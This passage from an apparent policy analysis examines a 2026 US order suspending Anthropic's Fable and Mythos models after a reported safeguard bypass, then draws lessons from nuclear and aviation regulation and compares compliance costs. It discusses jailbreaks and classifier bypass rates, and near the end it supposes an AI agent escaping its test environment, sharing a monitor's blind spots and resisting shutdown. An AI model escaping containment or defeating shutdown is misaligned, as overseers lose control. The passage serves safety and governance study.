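Neither argument easily supports this order. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without identifying which kinds of reply were dangerous or which controlled items they would help produce. Distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so it is a better reason to limit heavy automated use than to stop a foreign engineer from asking one question. Commerce had a stronger case for restricting the weights, but few people outside Anthropic's staff could have obtained them. Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible but thought a blanket ban would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

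No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### What the two sides disputed

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard, but disagreed about nearly everything else. The officials' accounts below come mainly from Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and from Rozenshtein's summary of statements by David Sacks, a Trump adviser.

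| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the finding? | It made a cyberweapon usable | It exposed a few minor, already known flaws |
| Could other models do the same? | No other model had reached the level of Mythos | Several weaker public models could |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, it declined to fix or withdraw Fable | No, it did not refuse to resolve the issue |
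| Had officials accepted the release? | Anthropic failed to honour a recent executive order on AI security | The government explicitly approved it |

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June is weak support for the officials. It set up a voluntary review of new models and, as Perez notes, expressly did not authorise compulsory approval before release.

On the technical question, more of the public evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. It says Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case, and that every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the contents of Amazon's report, which Anthropic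 had shared with her. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose the reviewer, and the government has published no analysis of its own that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

However, the officials' concern does not depend entirely on what Amazon's researchers obtained. Fable's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and a model that, by Anthropic's account, outperforms all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small breach might have been the first sign of a much larger one. When Anthropic released Fable, it said that no safeguard could be perfect, and it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable by 30 June.

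*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) separates two theories of when to restrict a model. Under the first, officials ask how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough to justify a restriction, even if other models have it. Hoefer takes the second theory seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

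The two theories can lead to different decisions. In the earlier example, a stop costing $500 million was worthwhile if the chance of a $100 billion disaster was above 0.5%. If attackers could cause nine-tenths of that harm with other models, the stop would avert only $10 billion, and the chance would have to be above 5%. A government that ignores the alternatives will stop too many models. But the same calculation supports the government's decision if it had good reason to think the breach would give attackers abilities that only Mythos had.

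### The fix

Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company worked with the government to train it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But an attacker can try again, and if 1% of attempts got through, 50 independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Anthropic responds that what gets through lacks the detail an attacker needs, and that it also monitors for patterns of misuse. According to the company, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to see why officials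 had to cut off the whole model.

### How well the order worked as an emergency power

Lutnick had no published trigger to apply. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but developers could not have looked up that standard beforehand. On 18 June four House members, including Obernolte and Lieu, wrote to Lutnick to ask which criteria he had used, whether other models had the same ability and what would end the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A well-drafted emergency statute would answer most of the letter's 12 questions in advance.

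The evidence was thin when the order took effect. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. This alone doesn't make the order wrong, since a small chance of a very large disaster can justify a short suspension. Keeping the reasons secret after the immediate danger had passed is much harder to excuse. Perez noted in October that the government had disclosed no specific national-security finding.

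The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A way past Fable's safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet on paper the order left Americans free to use Fable. It also barred security staff in allied countries who wanted to repair their own systems. The order shut down all access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

Including Mythos 5 in the order made little sense as a response to Amazon's finding, because the model's users were vetted partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards. It makes more sense as a response to the earlier worry about access linked to China. Lutnick's second letter supports this reading. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. Two separate orders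 would have been better, one limiting who could use Mythos and another requiring Fable to block more cybersecurity requests until the fix was ready.

Anthropic could seek review of the order only by negotiating or suing. The order lasted 18 days, and it probably would not have received ordinary court review under the FRONTIER Act either, since a provisional order could run for 45 days.

The restart was the best part of the process. Access returned in stages, first to known organisations and then to the public, after Anthropic built a specific safeguard and government researchers tested it. But nobody had set out the conditions at the start. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns. According to press accounts, officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased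 Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls such a standard unattainable in practice. If officials had insisted on it, Fable might never have returned.

Anthropic also made broader promises to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Several would be sensible routine duties. But Anthropic agreed to them while Lutnick was deciding whether its main product could go back on sale, and the promises don't apply to other developers. Anthropic asked for a statutory process, with rules that apply equally to its competitors, both in its June statement and when Fable returned.

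Commerce argues that it had to act with the tools it had. A spokesman told Semafor that the department had worked diligently to protect both security and American leadership, and had done so in just two weeks. Mayer Brown finds some basis in the public record for the risk that foreign intelligence services would use these models, but calls a worldwide restriction on those grounds unprecedented. Congress had given officials no AI-specific power to halt a model, so their lawful alternatives were limited. That is a good argument for creating such a power, but it does not explain why the letter contained no reasons.

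### What the order cost

No one has measured the total losses to users or to Anthropic. The company said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but many of them could switch to its older models. Fable had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have become heavily dependent on it. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* reports that Legion claimed in its lawsuit that each day without Fable disrupted its product and operations, but no court tested this claim.

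In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task, usually with no contractual right to compensation. Organisations that used Mythos to find their own security flaws may have lost more. Approved American organisations went without the new version for two weeks. Foreign partners waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access.

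For Anthropic itself, the closest thing to an estimate is a forecast by the research company FutureSearch of how the ban would affect Anthropic's planned share sale. After Commerce lifted the order, the pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value rose from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while the central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. The central date for the sale moved from December to November. These figures are a model's predictions about investors and don't measure actual losses.

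The fix continues to affect customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Foreign governments also learned that Washington could remove a model from their hospitals and banks overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with GPS. The United States kept the ability to deny others the signal, and Europe, a longtime ally, built its own system, Galileo. Most countries can't build a competitive frontier model, so they may turn to openly available Chinese models instead. CEPA, a think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. This shift could become the order's most damaging consequence, but the effect of one 18-day restriction on decisions that take years is very hard to isolate.

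### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Critics also suspected that the order had more to do with Anthropic than with Fable, because the government had used a security power against the company only months before. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. After the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation, which no American business had received before, barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

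Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings and reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

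The government's argument has some merit, since an army cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might restrict during an operation. But any company that hosts or updates a model can influence it. The dispute was about the limits Anthropic wanted in its contract, and the Pentagon could have avoided those by buying from another company. Even if the designation was lawful, officials used a security power to settle a disagreement over contract terms.

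It is less clear whether the same motive lay behind the June order. Fortune (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated that weekend by posting that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that the government applied export controls selectively to a company it disliked. Its evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could produce the same results and remained on sale.

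A White House official told Axios that the June order was completely unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. The administration had approved wider access to Mythos after that dispute began, and it lifted the order within three weeks. It also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that OpenAI agreed but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. The request shows that officials' concern extended beyond Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request before release and Anthropic received an order afterwards.

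This evidence does not show that the June order was a punishment. If Lutnick had given a technical reason in his letter, outside experts could have checked it against the behaviour of other models, and that suspicion would have been much easier to confirm or dismiss.

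## What nuclear power and aviation found

Nuclear and aviation regulators have used both routine duties and emergency powers for decades, so people who write about AI often borrow from them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use the American aviation, drug and nuclear regulators as models for a system that would require developers to get government approval before releasing an AI model. Ziosi and colleagues mention AI risk-management methods adapted from nuclear power and aviation. Both industries became very safe, but their regulators made some serious mistakes.

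### The accident that nuclear regulators prepared for

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms, and water carries the heat away. After the chain reaction stops, the radioactive fuel still gives off heat, at first about 7% of the reactor's earlier power. If the water escapes and nothing replaces it, the fuel can melt.

In the late 1940s nobody could estimate how likely this was, so an American advisory committee led by the physicist Edward Teller relied on distance. It wanted an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor would have needed a radius of five miles. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the rule soon proved unworkable, even on the huge government reservation at Hanford.

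Regulators turned instead to lists of "credible" accidents and required designers to show that a plant could survive each one. Engineers used their judgement to decide which accidents were credible, including a loss of outside electricity but not a meteor strike. The most important accident was the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, and most safety work went into preparing for it.

Early attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster failed. General Electric tried in 1953 to combine the chances of all the small failures that could lead to one, but its staff couldn't think of every path to disaster, and its statisticians didn't understand reactors. For a 1957 government study, some experts refused to give any figure, because giving one would imply that the probability could be known. In the 1960s a contractor estimated the yearly chance of catastrophe at between one in 100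 million and one in 10 quadrillion. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The contractor had trouble with common-cause failures, such as two pumps that break because the same worker serviced both incorrectly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to AI forecasts would have been a fair description of nuclear forecasts at that time.

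### Adding up the ways to fail

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full attempt to estimate the risk of a reactor accident. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people on it for three years. American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the yearly chance of a meltdown was below 1.5% per reactor. Rasmussen's team therefore studied reactor parts, such as pumps and valves, that had failed often enough to leave records. Much of the data came from chemical plants and fossil-fuel power stations.

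The team combined these records with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a leak, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to its possible causes. If either of two causes is enough, their probabilities roughly add. If both are needed and they are independent, their probabilities multiply. In the study's example, the safety systems lose electricity if either the alternating or the direct current fails. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing electricity is about 0.002.

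That result can go into a simple event tree with two steps after the initial leak. Suppose a reactor has a small leak once in 100 years, and its emergency cooling fails 1% of the time even when it has electricity (both figures are invented).

| Electricity | Emergency cooling | Yearly probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (0.998) | Works (0.99) | 0.01 × 0.998 × 0.99 = 0.00988 | Fuel stays cool |
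| Works (0.998) | Fails (0.01) | 0.01 × 0.998 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | Fuel melts |
| Fails (0.002) | Cannot run (1) | 0.01 × 0.002 × 1 = 0.00002 | Fuel melts |

Adding the probabilities of the two bad outcomes gives about 0.00012 per year, or one meltdown in 8,300 years. The last row shows why dependence between systems matters. An analyst who forgot that the cooling needs electricity would multiply by 0.01 again and estimate that outcome at once in 5 million years instead of once in 50,000.

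Now suppose that a large pipe breaks only once in 10,000 years, but that the safety systems are ten times as likely to fail after a large break as after a small leak. Large breaks would melt the fuel about once in 83,000 years. Small leaks would cause ten times as many meltdowns, even though each leak is much easier to handle.

The real study had thousands of branches, but it reached the same conclusion. According to Bartel, small leaks mattered more than people had thought, and large breaks mattered less. Human error and mistakes in testing or maintenance often contributed more to the failure of a safety system than faulty hardware did. The study put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, which was higher than experts had expected, but it found that most meltdowns would do less harm outside the plant than many people feared.

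These totals were less certain than they looked. The team's failure rates for individual parts were generally uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) conceded in the study that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete. In 1978 a review led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. But a ranking of dangers can be right even when the total is badly wrong, and Lewis's group agreed that regulators had neglected small leaks and human error.

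### Three Mile Island

Two months later, at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to one of the cooling systems stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, calls this first failure "extremely small and unimportant". The reactor shut down automatically, but a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

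A light in the control room showed that the valve had been signaled to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators trusted the light, and the leak went on for more than two hours. They also turned off pumps that the reactor needed because their instruments misled them. Part of the core melted, though the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactivity.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission chaired by Kemeny, a mathematician. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC had concentrated on large breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size. It also found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had not put safety first. Staff labelled a safety problem "generic" if it affected many plants, and could then license each plant without solving it.

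One member, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, qualified this in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, which points out that engineers had already analysed and predicted accidents of this type. If anything, this makes the NRC look worse. There had also been a near miss in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the problem after about 20 minutes. Nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

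Regulators were right not to ignore large breaks. No commercial reactor has ever had one, and careful preparation may be part of the reason. Regulators were also right to worry about meltdowns, but their idea of how one would start was too narrow. This supports Kasirzadeh's case for rules about failures that engineers can observe. But reactors have thousands of small faults, and Rasmussen's team found out which ones mattered by starting from the catastrophe and working backwards.

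### How the 737 MAX passed certification

Aviation regulators have a much fuller accident record to learn from than nuclear regulators had in 1979, because there have been so many flights. Every new airliner design must also pass a long routine certification before it can carry passengers. The Boeing 737 MAX passed in March 2017.

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

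The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the certification and published its final report in September 2020. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

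Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Most pilots didn't know the software existed.

The routine duty failed even though Boeing completed the whole process. The FAA had a detailed procedure and expert staff, but it relied on Boeing for the facts, and the safety assessment contained one wrong assumption about pilots.

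### Why the grounding came too late

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond if the nose kept moving down, though it could have grounded the model. The order did not mention MCAS by name.

In early December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which the agency took to be several decades. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

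The estimate made that decision look less reckless than it was. Spread evenly over 40 years, 15 crashes would mean about a 12% chance of one in any four months. But the estimate covered a future fleet of thousands, and fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service at the time. If the future fleet were on average ten times as large as the one in service, the chance of a crash during a four-month wait would fall to about 1%. An official could have thought this tolerable for a short time, particularly with new instructions in the manual.

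On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its crew had started the recommended procedure but could not regain control. Two crashes within five months, in such a small fleet, strongly suggest that the FAA's estimate was far too low. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March, when the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes.

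The FAA had everything supporters of an emergency power for AI usually ask for: clear legal authority, technical staff, a recent disaster and even a numerical estimate of the risk. But it had not set a level of risk at which it would have to act, and it waited for proof of a common cause when a strong suspicion would have justified at least a pause.

Certification and the decision to keep flying also shared a weakness. Both relied on pilots responding correctly, so both failed when pilots didn't. Reactor engineers would call this a common-cause failure. The FRONTIER Act could create a similar weakness, because the same IVO would make the routine assessments and warn of imminent danger. If that IVO misjudged a model, both protections could fail, which is another reason to have a different IVO repeat some assessments.

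The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Before the plane could fly again, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors and limit how often it could act, and pilots had to train in a simulator. These conditions addressed the known causes of the crashes, and an emergency order for AI should aim to do the same.

The FAA can act faster. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. The defect was much easier to understand than faulty software, and the panels were fairly quick to inspect. But the agency also had the recent example of 2019, when it did not ground the 737 MAX until after a second fatal crash.

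### Powers that officials hardly use

Other emergency powers are used even less often. Under American drug law, the health secretary can immediately suspend a drug's approval if it presents an imminent hazard to the public. Secretaries appear to have done so only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin, which could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The order still allowed 90 days before general sales had to end. In August 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended the weedkiller DCPA, using its emergency power over pesticides for the first time in almost 40 years.

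A regulator's power to issue orders may work even if it is never used, because companies often withdraw a product when asked, knowing that an order could follow. But the power may also go unused because it is too hard to use or because officials are too cautious. Counting orders can't show which explanation is right. A better record would include each time staff recommended an order or asked a company to stop, and what happened next. The same information would show whether a power to regulate AI was deterring dangerous behaviour or having no effect.

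### How far the comparison with AI holds

Rasmussen's team lacked data on meltdowns, so it used records of broken pumps and valves. AI has a growing record of incidents, but an AI system's parts are harder to separate than a reactor's. An analyst could draw an event tree in which an agent leaves its test environment, the monitoring software misses it and the staff fail to stop it. But if the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, both may have the same blind spot. Multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would repeat the 1960s contractor's mistake.

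AI models also change much faster than pumps, which can stay in production for decades. The MAX shows that even a moderate redesign can make an old safety record less useful. Earlier 737s had flown safely for years, but without this version of MCAS. A developer's assurance that a new model is much like the last one deserves at least as much suspicion as a similar assurance about a redesigned aircraft.

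The largest gap is in basic knowledge. The reactor study's engineers could locate every large source of radioactivity in a plant and knew that a major release required the fuel to melt, so they could ignore thousands of harmless faults. Nobody has a comparable account of what must happen inside an AI model before it can cause a catastrophe, so an AI event tree could leave out an entire branch without anyone noticing. The tree could still help with dangers that people have already thought of.

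Finally, unlike a stuck valve, a capable AI agent might get around an attempt to stop it. Perez regards this possible resistance as the new feature of AI agents. Suppose a dangerous agent escapes once in ten years, and a shutdown fails 1% of the time in ordinary tests. If the two failures were independent, an escape that nobody could stop would happen once in 1,000 years. But if any agent that can escape can also defeat the shutdown half the time, it would happen once in 20 years. Shutdown tests therefore need to include agents that are trying to avoid being shut down.

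The reactor study's general method is still worth copying for AI, because it requires people to write down how they think a disaster would happen. Its probabilities are much less applicable. Modern aviation's safety doesn't show that certification alone would make AI safe, because airlines also learned a great deal from crashes, and an AI regulator would hope never to see comparable disasters.

### Approving models like drugs

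Aircraft certification is an example of what Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, calls approval regulation. A company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can proceed. Because the regulator can refuse approval, it can also influence how companies run the tests. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval system would suit frontier models and find that it fits poorly in several respects.

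| What approval relies on | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that users can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known kinds of harm | Doctors know to look for liver damage, for example | Some harms may be ones nobody has imagined |
| Tests that the regulator can see | Companies register drugs before human trials | Developers can test privately and share only part of the results |
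| Products that are hard to make in secret | Insurers, doctors and the police notice unapproved drugs | Large training runs are visible to computing providers, but later changes may not be |
| Little danger before approval | An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf | A thief could copy an unreleased model |

The first row creates a practical problem. If every modification needs approval, the regulator will get more applications than it can handle. If only new models need approval, a company can get a model approved and then add a tool that makes it far more dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would face a version of this problem when deciding which changes require a new report.

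Unknown harms are harder to deal with. Carpenter (2024) suggests in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that regulators might need a "speculative pathology", the study of harms that have not happened yet. General Electric's staff had to do something like this in 1953, and they could not think of enough possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell give a more recent warning from finance, where regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

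Even the FDA struggles to enforce duties once a product is on sale. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies (31%) five years later. An AI regulator that approved a model on the condition that its developer test it later would need a way to withdraw approval if the developer never did the tests.

Some features of approval might suit AI better. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want a good reputation with the regulator that will judge their next one. Frontier developers release models often and also depend heavily on the latest, so the same incentive could work on them. High training costs may keep the number of companies small enough to supervise, although cheaper methods could change that.

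Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, but they favour learning from milder forms of regulation and improving the tests first. Carpenter thinks AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make experiments less risky, but Winter and Bullock think early rules are hard to repeal. In case Winter and Bullock are right, Congress could start by requiring approval only for models that cross a defined danger threshold, and set a date on which the requirement would lapse unless Congress voted to renew it.

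## What each approach costs and what it displaces

An approval system like the FDA's is expensive mainly because it delays products. Audits and reports cost money every year even if nothing goes wrong, while an emergency power costs little until an official uses it. The approaches also differ in who pays for them.

| Cost | Where it mostly comes from | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance work | Routine duties | Developers, who may pass some of it on to customers |
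| Later releases | Approval systems, and duties that a developer must finish before release | Developers, and users who have to wait |
| Interrupted services | Emergency orders | The model's users and its developer |
| Expert public staff | Both | Taxpayers, or developers if the agency charges fees |
| Harm that nobody prevents | Weak or postponed duties, and orders that come too late | Anyone the model harms, including people in other countries |

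Most published estimates cover only compliance work, which is the easiest of these to price.

### Estimates of compliance costs

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the cost of the EU AI Act at no more than about €10,000 for a company that sells a high-risk system and already follows standard business procedures. Some would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total for all companies is €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. These figures come from the Commission's 2021 assessment of its proposal. The Commission acknowledges in the 2025 document that it has no reliable calculations from experience, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

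*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might avoid the Act's requirements, cites much higher estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, or 17% on top of development costs. Much of the gap probably depends on what a company already has. The 2021 assessment priced a quality management system, the procedures a firm uses to control how it designs and tests products, at roughly €330,000. A maker of medical devices will usually have one, but a start-up that ranks job applicants may not.

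The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the most detailed cost figures for general-purpose models. The non-profit, which was arguing for stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the toughest draft then under negotiation. It assumed a developer would need five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation and a quality management system.

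| Training computation | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €2 billion | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These rough calculations leave out delay, which could cost more than the work itself. The Future Society assumed that the extra testing of the larger model would take more than five months. If all of it happened after the model was finished, and investors wanted a 10% yearly return on their €2 billion, the wait would cost them about €88 million. The real figure should be much lower, since the chips can do other work and some testing can happen during development. But even a tenth of €88 million would be six times the compliance cost.

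The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that official US estimates of compliance costs are too low. California expected a company to spend 120 hours in the first year complying with a rule on risk assessments. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* reports that two of the chatbots asked to act as compliance officers projected 400 to 580 hours. These projections are weak evidence because, like California's figure, they are guesses.

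AEI used chatbots again to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, and arrived at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. According to AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, the definitions were so broad that the State Water Board warned they might cover Excel workbooks. If a bill that broad applies to many companies, even a modest cost for each adds up to a very large total.

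The frontier bills cover very few companies. A developer that barely qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act would spend about $333 million a year on AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, which would add at least 0.3% to that spending. Public costs are less clear. A California Legislature fiscal analysis of SB 53 describes the cost of enforcing the bill's whistleblower rules only as "unknown but potentially significant".

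The Commission estimates that it would need 53 more staff, mostly to supervise systems built on general-purpose models, at about €60,000 each per year. The Future Society found Anthropic advertising a job testing models for dangerous abilities at about €425,000. Paying all 53 at that rate would cost €22.5 million a year instead of €3.2 million, still far less than companies would spend on compliance. Governments that economise on these salaries are making a mistake, because every other part of the system depends on officials who can recognise a bad audit.

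### Why Europe postponed its high-risk duties

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, moving those dates to 2 December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Most transparency duties kept their original start date of August 2026.

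The main reason was that companies needed technical standards and national regulators, and both were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the Act, and can sometimes assess itself instead of paying an outsider. The European standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Many governments also failed to name their regulators on time, and without them nobody could authorise the outside assessors, as the head of the assessors' trade body told Euronews (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025).

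The Commission estimated that waiting for standards would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year, because compliance would cost 34% more without standards. The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to prepare early, which received 44 responses. Two-fifths of those who answered the question about added cost gave no figure, and they all seem to have been counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the 34% to about 57%.

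The estimated saving may therefore be too low, but the Commission did not quantify the harm that the duties would have prevented during the delay. It accepted that the delay could postpone benefits for fundamental rights and called this proportionate. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the savings estimates are one-sided and that nobody comprehensively assessed the changes.

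With the 34% added, the duties would cost roughly €268 million to €804 million a year, or 60 cents to €1.80 per person in the EU. If they would prevent more harm than that, starting them on time was worthwhile even without standards. This comparison leaves out products stuck waiting for an assessor, which might have been the more serious problem.

Civil society groups had opposed any delay. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) blamed industry for much of the trouble with the standards that companies were now using as a reason to wait. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argued that the changes would undermine businesses that had already worked to comply. Companies that prepared on time have now spent more than competitors that waited, which may discourage both from preparing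 early for the next deadline.

A short postponement was probably reasonable because the assessors were not ready. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* also calls the extension defensible while standards are missing, but expresses concern about a wider retreat. The Commission first proposed starting the duties once standards or other guidance were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates seem wiser, because companies help to write the standards and could otherwise have gained time by finishing them late.

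### A steady cost and an occasional one

Suppose a legislature is choosing between a yearly audit and an emergency power. Every figure in this table is illustrative.

| | Audit duty | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per year | $200 million | $20 million |
| Cost of each order | None | $500 million |
| Number of orders | None | One every five years |
| Average cost per year | $200 million | $120 million |
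| Share of the risk removed | 20% | 10% |
| Average yearly saving, if a $100 billion disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year | $400 million | $200 million |
| Net yearly benefit | $200 million | $80 million |

The audit costs more than the other policy, but it is the better choice whenever the yearly chance of disaster is above 1%. Below 1%, neither policy pays for itself.

The audit is the better choice if it removes 20% of the risk and the power removes 10%. The power becomes better if it removes more than 16%, or if the audit removes less than 14%. Nobody has measured either share, so both are guesses, and a small change in either can reverse the result.

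The number of orders matters less to the ranking. Even if the threat of an order were enough and officials never issued one, the power would still rank second. But if they issued one more often than about once every two years and nine months, the power would cost more than it saved. The $500 million is also a guess, since there is no measured total even for the June 2026 withdrawal.

The legislature could adopt both. If the power removes 10% of the risk that remains after the audits, it saves another $160 million a year and costs $120 million. If the audits also give officials better warnings, so that the power removes 20% of the remaining risk, it saves $320 million. This is a good argument for combining the two, provided the auditors find things that officials would otherwise miss.

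The power does have a political advantage, though, that doesn't show up in the averages. In four years out of five it costs $20 million, a tenth as much as the audit, so it looks cheap in a budget. But in the fifth year one developer and its customers lose $500 million, and they will probably complain much more loudly than a group of companies that each pay for an audit every year.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

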